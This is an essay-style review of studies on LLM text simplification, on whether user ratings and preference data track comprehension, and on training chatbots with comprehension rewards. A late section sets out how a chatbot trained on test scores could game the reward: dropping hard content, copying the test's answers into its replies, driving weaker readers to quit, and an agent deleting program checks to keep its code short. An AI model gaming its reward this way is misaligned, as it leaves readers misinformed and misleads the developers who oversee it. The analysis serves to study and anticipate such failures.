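Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) ran a trial roughly ten times the size of earlier ones for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. The paper reports 4,563 adult participants, though its tables add up to 4,813. The 31 passages came from biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computing. One of Google's Gemini models rewrote each passage, with instructions to make it easier to read while keeping all the information. Google had refined those instructions over 824 rounds, using other Gemini models to score the rewrites for ease and faithfulness and to suggest changes.

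Each participant read the passages on one subject in one of six conditions. They saw the original, the rewrite or both, and they answered questions either with the text still on the screen or without it. Each passage had two questions with five options each. The researchers wrote these from the originals without seeing the rewrites, so they could not tailor the questions to the AI's wording.

When people could still see the text, they answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the rewrite, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Taking the text away lowered scores by up to about nine points, but scores were still about four points higher with the rewrite.

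With five options, chance alone gives 20%, so correcting for guessing gives:

original: (0.443 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.304

rewrite: (0.482 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.353

On an average question, the rewrite helped about one more reader in 20, and nearly two thirds still didn't know the answer. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that some paid participants hurried, which would have lowered scores in every group and probably made the gain look smaller.

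The gain also varied by subject. It was 14.6 points for biomedical papers (8.7 to 20.6), or about 18 after correcting for guessing, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. The six subjects had similar numbers of participants, so the overall gain of 3.9 implies that people reading about biology or literature averaged about two points worse with the rewrites. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the rewrites helped these readers, even though they felt more confident in their answers.

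Rewriting may help most when a passage is full of technical terms that the AI can explain. The question with the largest gain, 38 points, concerned a disease that combines emphysema with fibrosis of the lungs. The original passage mentions "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the rewrite describes widespread scarring of the lung tissue. The correct option was "Lung tissue is destroyed, and scarring develops." Readers of the original had to know that fibrosis means scarring, but readers of the rewrite could match the word "scarring" in the passage to the same word in the correct option.

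The two questions with the next largest gains, 28 points each, follow the same pattern. One rewrite explains metabolic processes as the ways the body uses energy, and the correct option mentions using energy. The other replaces "locomotor stimulation" with "movement", and the correct option says that mice moved around. The rewrites helped people with vocabulary, but some people may only have matched words in the rewrite to words in the correct option. Answering these questions also didn't require using the information.

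The trial also left out many of the people who might need simpler text. Guidroz and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and anyone for whom English was neither a native nor a main language. They also sensibly excluded people with a background in the subject, who might have answered from memory. Of the participants, 86% said they were very or extremely confident in understanding complex written English, and at most 3% had not finished high school. Weaker readers might gain more from a rewrite because the original is harder for them, or less because the rewrite is still too hard.

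### AI summaries against human ones

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared plain-language summaries written by GPT-4 with ones written by people. The researchers took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers that already had human-written summaries for the public. They had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions, such as to be simple or to stay faithful to the source. Then 150 online workers without medical training each read one version at a time, rated it, and answered three multiple-choice questions on the purpose, methods and results of the study it described.

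The workers rated the AI and human summaries about equally for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness. The GPT-4 summaries meant to be especially simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. But people answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Guo and colleagues plot these scores but don't state them in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The amount people could recall afterward did not differ significantly.

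The researchers collected 1,750 responses, dropped those with missing answers and used the other 1,346 to compare the summaries. For some later analyses, they also dropped people who failed an attention check or whose completion time fell outside the middle half, leaving 459. The time rule always removes half of the responses, including those of slow, careful readers.

The main comparison doesn't depend on that rule, but it includes people who failed the attention check. Careless answers usually shrink a difference between groups rather than create one, so they probably don't explain the advantage of the human summaries. Missing answers could be a bigger problem if people gave up more often on some versions than on others.

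The human-written summaries may have done better partly because people who write for the public often add definitions, examples and context that the abstract leaves out. Across all the summaries, people who rated useful background one standard deviation higher scored about 4.5 percentage points higher on the questions, on average (1.3 to 7.8). The differences were similar for ratings of faithfulness (4.8 points) and simplicity (3.7 points).

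Guo and colleagues conclude that added background helps lay readers. This is plausible and fits the gains in Google's trial from explaining terms such as fibrosis. But people rated the background after answering the questions, and someone who has understood a summary may rate everything in it more highly. A direct test would compare how well people understand the same summary with and without the added background.

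These results can be consistent with Google's because the two trials compared AI text with different things. Guidroz and colleagues used a difficult original, while Guo and colleagues used a plain summary written by a person. Suppose 40% of readers can answer a question after reading a technical abstract, 50% after an AI rewrite and 55% after a good human summary. The AI rewrite will then do better than the abstract in one trial and worse than the human summary in another. Most lab reports and leases have no human-written plain version, so comparison with the original is usually more relevant for them.

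*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which people understood AI summaries better than those by human experts, which might also seem to contradict Guo and colleagues. Each of the 120 participants read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. For each case, they saw either a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or one that GPT-4 had written for a seventh-grade reader. With GPT-4's summaries, about 80% of answers correctly identified which way the court had ruled, roughly 11 percentage points more than with Justia's. Because the question had only two options, correcting for guessing doubles the gap to about 22 points.

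Justia's summaries were short but difficult, scoring at the level of university graduates on a readability formula. Ash and colleagues therefore showed that GPT-4 could beat experts who had not written very plainly. Their test was also narrow, since someone can know that a ruling went against a union without knowing why. The researchers had told GPT-4 to persuade readers that the ruling was right, which may have made the outcome especially obvious.

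### Medical reports

A German trial tested something closer to what a patient might ask a chatbot to do. For *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (2026), Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues used ChatGPT in late 2024 to simplify five documents written by physicians. They recruited 576 patients without medical training at a department of oral and facial surgery in Mainz. Each read either the original or the simplified version of one document, then rated it and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

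| Document | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, ChatGPT's version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 |
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 |

On average, people answered 82.2% of questions correctly with the simplified versions and 62.2% with the originals. This 20-point gain is somewhat larger than the one Google found for biomedical papers. Doctors write these reports for one another, using abbreviations and specialist terms, so an AI has a lot to explain.

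The pathology report was the exception, since its gain in tested understanding could be due to chance. Stephan and colleagues suggest that pathology reports contain abstract classifications that are hard to put into everyday language. People still rated the simplified version as significantly clearer, better structured and more useful, so a reader could prefer such a report and still not know what it said about the tumor.

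The trial used only one document of each type, so another pathology report might have given a better result and another discharge summary a worse one. About a quarter of participants also dropped out before finishing the questions. None of the participants were reading about their own health. The researchers did not record participants' education, so they can't tell whether the simplified versions helped less educated patients.

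Other trials of AI rewriting have measured only perceived understanding. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in Korea, one with 500 people who had trouble sleeping and one with 500 smokers. Participants read about software designed to treat their problem, in either the manufacturer's text or GPT-4o's version. On a scale from 0 to 4, perceived understanding of the insomnia software rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with GPT-4o's version and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the manufacturer's text. For the smoking software, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with GPT-4o's version and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the manufacturer's text.

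Even after reading the simpler versions, people on average rated their understanding below the middle of the scale. GPT-4o's versions also had bold type and clear paragraphs, while the manufacturers' versions were plain text, so better formatting might explain some of the improvement. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they asked no factual questions.

In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients likewise rated AI summaries of fistula scans as much easier to understand than the original reports, especially in complex cases. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned trials in which 600 neurosurgery patients in Dresden would discuss their own documents with a doctor, half of them after reading an AI version that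 staff had checked against the original. This is more realistic than an online survey, but the trials would measure understanding with a single self-rating. None of these three projects can show whether patients learned what the documents said.

### What a simpler version can lose

Suppose a chatbot shortens the earlier reply about acetaminophen to "Take two tablets when your head hurts, up to eight a day." The reader no longer has to multiply, and almost everyone could state the daily limit. But the new version leaves out the instructions to wait at least four hours between doses and to count the acetaminophen in other medicines. Someone could understand it perfectly and still take too much by adding a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen to the eight tablets.

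Something similar happened in Google's trial, in the passage about lung disease that produced the largest gain. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite says that it is "becoming more common". Neither of the two questions covered this point, so readers who formed a false belief lost no points. Writing questions from the original protects a trial only against the errors that the questions cover.

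*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such errors in 345 plain-language summaries of medical trials by three older models. Two senior medical students shared the scoring, with 75 summaries scored by both. They rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary described the patients, treatment, comparison treatment, outcomes and results, and also checked anything the model had added.

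| Model | Average accuracy (1 to 4) | Change in Flesch-Kincaid grade | Summaries with a non-factual addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | 0.6 harder | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 2.9 easier | 31% |
| Llama 2 | 3.00 | 2.9 easier | 38% |

Alpaca was the most accurate largely because it copied much of the original wording, and its summaries were no easier to read. Llama 2 and GPT-4 explained more and made more mistakes. When summarizing a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetic rats, Llama 2 began by stating that raloxifene can help prevent weak bones from diabetes, as if the question were already settled. When summarizing a trial of knee injections, GPT-4 added advice that morphine could help "granny or grandpa".

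But many additions were accurate and useful. GPT-4 explained what whiplash is, and Llama 2 changed "third molars" to "wisdom teeth". A model that never added anything would avoid the advice about grandparents, but it would also leave out background that lay readers may need. In the table, GPT-4 and Llama 2 lowered the grade by the same amount but GPT-4 was more accurate, which suggests that accuracy and simplicity can improve together to some extent.

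AI summaries can also make claims too broad. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a claim as broader if the summary dropped a limit on whom the claim applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 made claims broader in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

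One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A parent who read the summary would not learn that the trial lasted 26 weeks or that it compared the drug with a placebo rather than another drug.

For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in those written for doctors by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*. Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. The Claude models' summaries, however, did not differ significantly from the originals, and the same request made broad claims rarer in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

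Peters and Chin-Yee's method probably exaggerates the harm. It counts a change from "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" as broadening the claim, although few readers would be misled. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They also asked for summaries, not simpler language, so their percentages may not apply to a chatbot that rewrites a report sentence by sentence.

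Newer models still overstate research in at least one related task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six current systems on 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered. GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied when asked for a judgment, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. The models tended to exaggerate what related papers had established, but they caught most of these exaggerations when asked to check the papers separately. Building answers from the separate judgments and checks raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied to 95%. A similar check might catch overstatements such as "becoming more common" before a patient reads them.

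To check whether simplifying lost any information, Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times and compared all 50 versions with a list of the original's medical content. They found nothing missing. But such a list reveals omissions better than subtle changes of meaning, and independent medical experts did not review every version. Trials could also ask readers some questions about the details that rewriting tends to lose, such as exceptions, time limits and how certain a finding is.

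### Can one version suit everyone?

An explanation that one reader needs may be tedious for another. August, Lo and colleagues tested this in *Know Your Audience* (2024), which reports three studies with about 200 people each. Participants read summaries of ten scientific papers. Each paper had a simple, a medium and a complex summary, and the complex one used sentences from the paper itself. A science writer wrote the simple and medium summaries for one study, and OpenAI models wrote them for the other two.

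When the science writer simplified the text, people who had never heard of the topic rated the simple version 1.5 points easier to read than the complex one on a five-point scale. Those who knew the topic best rated all three versions about the same. They also skipped an average of 0.7 more of the five sections in the simple version, and 0.9 more in the study that used GPT-3.

People skipped the section on the research's limitations most often, but it accounted for 25% of skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if they had skipped the five sections at random. This is only a small reason to worry that readers of a plain summary will miss the uncertainty. August and colleagues recorded ratings and clicks, and did not test understanding.

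The researchers measured how much information each version kept. The writer's simple summaries contained 48% of the facts in the complex versions, and GPT-3's contained 42%. For the third study, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain details instead of removing them. Its simple summaries kept 98% of the facts but averaged 1,005 words, about twice as long as the complex versions. People new to the topic still found them easier to read, but only by about 0.4 points, and the difference wasn't significant for other readers. A chatbot can evidently keep the qualifications in plain language, but the text is then much longer.

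Readers could instead choose a version themselves. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, most of them academics, a slider that switched a chatbot's answer between five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, though ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

The researchers then asked several recent models to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at adjusting jargon, but its jargon increased at every step for only 46% of the questions. This standard is strict, because one reversed step out of four counts as a failure. Even so, someone who moves the slider toward "simpler" will sometimes get an answer with more jargon. The easiest level was meant for college students, so the test provides little evidence of how well these models can write for people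 with low literacy.

Choosing a level also requires readers to judge what they already know. In Guo and colleagues' study, people who called themselves experts on a topic did worst on the multiple-choice questions, while those who were somewhat familiar with it did best. The study excluded anyone with medical training or graduate courses in biology, so many of these "experts" were probably overconfident or careless. A chatbot that gave them the most technical version on request would make their problem worse. Their answers to a question or two about the text would be a better guide to the version they need than their own ratings of their expertise.

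## Do ratings and preference data track understanding?

In Guo and colleagues' study, people's opinions of their own expertise were a poor guide to what they understood. But developers usually ask users what they think of a particular answer, which could still be informative if people can tell when they have understood something. Psychologists call this ability *metacomprehension* and have studied it since the late 1970s.

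### Judging one's own comprehension

In a typical experiment, as *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* describes, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. To compare a person's ratings with their scores, researchers often use a measure called *gamma*. They take every pair of texts for which both the ratings and the scores differ, and count how often the text with the higher rating also has the higher score:

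gamma = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (pairs that agree + pairs that disagree)

Gamma is 1 if the ratings always put the texts in the right order and 0 if they do no better than a coin toss. In their 2007 review, *Metacomprehension*, Dunlosky and Lipko called people's accuracy "quite poor". According to Chadwick (2023), in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, they found an average gamma of 0.27 across 36 experimental conditions, which means that the ratings ordered about 64% of pairs correctly. Two more recent meta-analyses that Chadwick cites found average correlations of 0.24 and 0.18.

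Gamma measures only whether people can tell which texts they understood better. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* distinguishes this from *absolute accuracy*, which is how close people's judgments come to their actual scores. People's absolute accuracy is often poor too. In 1985 experiments that Chadwick describes, students judged whether they could draw inferences from short passages and then marked inferences as true or false. Even when they gave the highest confidence rating, they were typically right less than 85% of the time, on questions where guessing would get 50%.

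Readers can also miss contradictions. In a 1979 experiment, undergraduates reported noticing only 23% of the inconsistencies in a set of texts. When the researcher told them to look for inconsistencies, they found 38% of those they had missed, which still left nearly half of the total unnoticed. They rated the inconsistent texts just as easy to understand as the coherent ones. Critics pointed out that readers may notice a contradiction and silently resolve it, so this method probably exaggerates how much people miss.

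Chadwick wanted to know whether these findings apply to health information, because British hospitals ask panels of volunteers to judge whether draft leaflets are clear. *Accuracy of Metacomprehension Judgements on Health-Related Texts*, by Chadwick, Davies and Costain, describes the first two of Chadwick's three studies. In one, 175 people read ten texts and answered four multiple-choice questions on each, and in the other, 225 people read 13 texts and answered six questions on each. In all three studies, people who rated their understanding of a text higher were only slightly more likely to answer its questions correctly. Good readers and people who knew more about health did not reliably judge their own understanding more accurately.

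Averaging many ratings would remove readers' errors if those errors were independent, but they may not be. Chadwick found that the link between ratings and scores was about equally weak for nearly everyone. One explanation Chadwick considers is that readers mostly rely on the same misleading cue. If that cue is how smoothly a text reads, averaging a thousand ratings will give a precise estimate that is still too high for smooth answers.

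In the third study, people also rated how well they understood particular ideas in each text. These ratings had two to three times as much effect on the predicted odds of a correct answer as ratings of the whole text. A question such as "How well do you understand which other medicines count toward the limit?" should therefore be more informative than "Was this answer clear?" Chadwick still found the specific ratings to be weak predictors, and cautioned that they were no substitute for a test.

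People judge their understanding much better after trying to recall what they read. When adults wrote down keywords for each text some time after reading it and then rated their understanding, gamma rose from 0.27 to about 0.70, or roughly 85% of pairs in the right order. Writing the keywords presumably showed them how much they could still remember. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) also concludes that reading an introduction to a subject need not leave people with a mistaken idea of how much they know. But a user who clicks thumbs-up immediately after reading a reply has not tried to recall it.

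### Ratings of explanations and AI answers

People seem especially prone to overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants lowered their ratings, an effect known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People may therefore overrate their understanding more when they ask why acetaminophen can damage the liver than when they ask how many tablets to take.

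Rozenblit and Keil measured what people thought they already knew, not what they had learned from a text. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may mistake access to an explanation for knowing it. This is speculation, but a German study points in a similar direction. Scharrer and colleagues had 73 people read real articles about health research, and the results suggested that easy, less detailed reporting can discourage readers from consulting an expert, according to The Psychologist. If a reader has missed an exception, consulting an expert might have been the last chance to catch the mistake.

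Studies have also found that people are too confident that AI answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Shekar and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to judge medical answers from doctors and from an AI. People trusted AI answers that physicians had classed as inaccurate about as much as they trusted the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the inaccurate answers.

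Both studies measured trust in the answer, which is different from understanding it. A reader may fully understand bad advice and give it five stars. Still, a user's rating probably combines trust and understanding, along with how kind or thorough the answer seemed, and a developer who sees only the rating can't separate them.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked about clarity separately. They took 90 questions that people had posted on a counseling website and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both the 150 lay participants and the 23 therapists rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The AI answers were also longer. The study didn't test what readers learned from either kind of answer, so the AI answers may have been clearer or only seemed so. Despite their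 ratings, 74% of participants said they would rather get help from a human therapist than from an AI.

The best evidence that ratings are informative comes from Guo and colleagues. Readers' ratings of coherence and informativeness predicted their test scores about as well as the ratings of background, faithfulness and simplicity did. This held whether or not the researchers excluded workers who were careless or unusually fast or slow. But only one of ten automatic measures of summary quality significantly predicted the scores.

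Ratings give some indication of whether an individual reader understood, and a better one than most of the automatic measures. But they may not show which of two systems people understand better, which is the kind of comparison a developer would care about most. The average ratings, for example, did not reflect the advantage of the human summaries over the AI ones.

### How choices become a reward

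Preference data usually contain choices between answers instead of ratings. To fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, the developer minimizes a quantity called the *loss*, which adds up the following term for every recorded choice:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

The loss is small when the reward model gives the chosen answer a much higher score and large when it gives the rejected answer a higher one. Suppose that 100 people compare the short acetaminophen reply with a longer, warmer one, and 70 choose the longer. If the reward model can fit these choices exactly, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 70%:

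r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

The difference of 0.85 correctly describes what people chose. But suppose a test shows that 60% of readers can work out a safe day's dosing from the short reply, and only 45% can from the long one. The 0.85 might then combine −0.50 for usefulness with +1.35 for warmth and apparent thoroughness, or it might be +0.85 for usefulness alone. The choices are the same in both cases, so no amount of similar data would show which is true.

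The developer then treats the score as a measure of how good the answer is and trains the chatbot to raise it. This step is questionable because it assumes that people choose what helps them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, point out that if the assumption fails, training may reward answers that only look useful. Developers could easily miss this problem, since they often also use preferences to evaluate the resulting model.

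Training can also turn a modest preference into a strong habit. A common objective is to maximize the average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the chatbot's earlier version. In theory, the best solution multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by:

e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A 70–30 split among raters can produce a more lopsided mixture of answers. If β is 0.25 and the earlier version was equally likely to give either acetaminophen reply, the trained version would in theory give the long one about 30 times as often as the short one. Real training stops short of this theoretical solution, and a larger β weakens the effect.

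### Do people choose the plan that helps them?

Balepur and colleagues tested the assumption directly with an interface called Planorama. They collected 150 math questions and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly without help. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans, or lists of steps, that guided the user without giving away the answer. For example, the first step in a plan for finding out where the first tsar was born might be to identify him.

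The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. Most of them first saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two at random. Users saw the plan's steps one at a time and had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for math and a web search for trivia. The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan.

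No user tried both plans for the same question, because the first attempt would have given away the answer. A plan could therefore look better than its rival just because stronger users happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

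Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ is how sharply that question and plan separate skilled users from unskilled ones. (This β is unrelated to the training penalty.) If γ is 1, a user whose skill exceeds the difficulty by one unit has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If the other plan makes the same question one unit harder, the chance falls to 50%. The model also used the time people took when they answered correctly. The more helpful plan was the one with the lower estimated difficulty.

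The researchers then checked how often other signals picked out the more helpful plan, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that more users chose | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that scored higher with a reward model (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Plan that worked better for an AI agent built on GPT-4o | 57.3% | 62.7% |

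None of the signals reached 63%. Across all 300 questions, users' choices identified the more helpful plan 54% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. The reward models did somewhat better at predicting users' choices, with 53% to 67% accuracy, as expected of models trained on preferences. But they did worse than guessing at picking the plan that worked better for the AI agent.

These figures probably understate the signals' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers' labels for the helpful plans must also contain errors. Each plan had only about eight attempts on average. If 70% of users could succeed with one plan and 50% with the other, comparing accuracy over eight attempts at each would identify the better plan only about 80% of the time. If the labels were right that often, a signal with a true accuracy of *a* would agree with them in 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) of cases.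 Users' 54% agreement therefore implies a true accuracy of about 56%. This correction is rough, but it suggests that noisy labels can't explain most of the problem.

A second comparison in the study didn't depend on those labels. Because Planorama assigned plans at random, some users received the plan they had chosen and others the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. Giving each user the plan they chose would therefore have helped little, and training a separate reward model for each user probably wouldn't have solved the problem either.

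### What people liked about the plans

Users tended to choose plans with fewer steps. For trivia, they also favored plans that repeated more words from the question, and for math, plans with repetitive wording, which may have looked well organized. A few such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences. They explained almost none of the variation in how helpful the math plans were, and 5% for the trivia plans. Shorter plans did help people with trivia, so users' preference for them was partly justified.

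A plan's Flesch readability score did not predict whether people chose it. In trivia, plans that scored as easier to read were slightly less helpful. The researchers suspect that the harder ones were more specific.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, users had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given that she had scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets in each. One plan used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other divided first, giving 23 points per game. Subtracting the 14 points from free throws and two-point baskets leaves nine, or three three-pointers. Most users preferred the plan that used totals, but only 30% of the people who tried it succeeded, while everyone who tried the other plan did.

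People who vote on an answer before using it also have no way to discover problems that are hard to foresee. One trivia plan asked users to find a director's "biggest box office hit," while the other asked for his "major films." The first was more popular, perhaps because it sounded more interesting, but the search tool sent several users who followed it to the wrong page.

The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most of the failures, by both users and the AI agent, came from carrying out a correct step incorrectly. One plan told a user to multiply the cost of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica," and the user counted six letters instead of seven. Similarly, many of Davis's patients counted out the wrong number of pills when given the correct instruction "two tablets by mouth twice daily."

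The experiment tested problem solving, which is related to comprehension but not the same. Someone can follow a plan to the right answer without understanding why it works, or understand it fully and still mistype a number. Participants also chose before trying a plan, while chatbot users sometimes rate an answer after acting on it. The result shows that people's preferences don't always match what helps them, at least on short tasks with definite answers, but it leaves open how often people prefer the health answer they understand less well.

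### Understanding less and choosing it anyway

People can also accurately judge their own understanding and then choose for other reasons. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Both used the same language model.

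Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own code from memory, such as what a piece did or how changing it would affect the game. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. When all the students later had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did not do much better, although they had started with better code.

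Students who used the agent reported understanding their code less well, and across the study, self-reported understanding correlated with test scores. Yet these students preferred the agent for future tasks. Even the chatbot group, who rated their understanding at 4.2 out of 5, preferred the agent to the chatbot (3.9 compared with 2.7), and rated the option of switching between the two slightly higher still. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes but acknowledged that this would be "detrimental in the long run."

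Preferring the agent may be reasonable. A student who wants a working game by tonight gains little from understanding every line of its code, but would gain a great deal if they had to maintain it next year. A patient reading about medicine is usually closer to the second case, since they have to carry out the advice themselves. In either case, a developer who learns only that people preferred the agent can't infer that they understood more with it, even if they all could have correctly said whether they did.

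### Training on what happens afterward

If people can't tell in advance what will help, developers could ask them later or measure what they achieved. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of the first approach called *hindsight* feedback. The evaluator rates an answer only after seeing its likely consequences, which a language model can simulate. In their experiments, models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate feedback.

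Asking people to rate an answer later makes the rating better informed only if the consequences have appeared by then and people can connect them with the answer. A shopper who follows a chatbot's advice and receives the wrong television will discover the mistake when it arrives. The results of health advice are often less clear. A person who takes too much acetaminophen, such as 6,000 mg in a day, may feel fine that evening and give the answer a good rating. People may also get worse after following excellent advice.

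The second approach is to reward results directly. In an earlier project from 2024, Balepur and other colleagues had students learn vocabulary from AI-written memory aids. They recorded which aids students said they liked and which ones helped them learn the words sooner. The two often differed, and the researchers trained a model on both. Learning a word is a convenient outcome to measure because an app can check it within days, and the student has to pass the same kind of test later in life.

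Measuring results costs more than collecting votes. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their study of 300 questions, and suggest that developers could measure results only in selected cases. They also warn that ignoring preferences altogether could produce a paternalistic chatbot that gives people what is good for them in a form they dislike. Its answers would not help people who stopped reading them.

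### How a comprehension reward could go wrong

A developer could also test readers on an answer and use their scores as the reward in training. This would reward answers for being understood rather than liked, but the chatbot would then learn to raise the scores by any means available, including some that would leave readers worse off.

The simplest way to raise the score is to leave out whatever is hard. The acetaminophen reply contained about six ideas. Suppose that readers understand five of them on average, and that a shorter reply contains only three, all of which readers understand. If the test covers only what each reply says, the full reply scores 83% and the short one 100%. Training would favor the short one, even if it omits the warning to count other medicines. If the test covers all six ideas for both replies, the full reply still scores 83% but the short one scores 50%, assuming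 that readers don't already know the rest. So before seeing the chatbot's reply, someone has to decide what a reader needs to know.

With a fixed list of questions, the chatbot can also learn to include the answers in its explanations. If a question always asks about someone who takes two tablets at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., the chatbot may start including that timetable and stating that the next dose must wait until morning. Nearly everyone would then answer correctly. Some readers would benefit from the example, but others would match the times without being able to plan doses for a day that began at 10 a.m. A mild form of this happened by accident in Google's trial of rewritten texts, when a rewrite used the same word as the correct option. Training a chatbot on the scores would reward it for doing this systematically.

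The reward could also rise because different people take the test. For example, 60 of 100 readers might read well and get 80% of the questions right, while the other 40 get 30%, for an average of 60%. If an answer is so long that half of the weaker readers give up before the questions, the average among those who remain rises to 67.5%, although nobody has understood more. Counting people who quit as having failed would stop long answers from gaining this way, but it would also penalize answers given to people who quit because they were busy.

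Finally, an answer can be easy to understand and wrong. A reply that gave the daily limit as 6,000 mg in one plain sentence would do very well on a test written from that reply. Developers would have to make sure that a high comprehension score could not offset a dangerous error that expert graders had found. Simpler targets raise the same concern. *(Im)Paired Programming* found that students understood code better when it had fewer lines and comments, and suggests using such measures in training, but warns that models might exploit them. An agent rewarded for short code could remove the checks that keep a program from failing, and a chatbot rewarded for short answers could leave out the cold remedy.

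## How could evidence be gathered from the people who use chatbots?

A developer needs evidence from people, whether it wants to train a chatbot on comprehension or only to find out if a new version is easier to follow. It could pay a panel to read answers and take a test, add short comprehension checks to the chatbot, look for signs of confusion in conversation logs, or ask users later what they did.

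| Source | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited panel | Comprehension of set answers, by literacy and language | Writing the tests and paying people | How people use answers to their own questions |
| Checks inside the chatbot | Comprehension of an answer the user wanted | Users' patience | People who skip the check |
| Conversation logs | What people typed next | Very little | Mistakes that users don't notice |
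| Follow-up | What people report or show they did | Weeks of waiting, and dropouts | Why they did it |

### When someone asks again

Chat logs are the cheapest source of evidence because developers already have them. A user who asks the same thing twice may not have understood the first reply. In *SimXAI* (2026), 30 lay people questioned two chatbots that explained a model's predictions about diabetes, and the researchers counted repeated and rephrased questions as signs of breakdown. The researchers could also check directly whether people had learned what they needed, because they had set nine questions with known answers, which ordinary logs lack.

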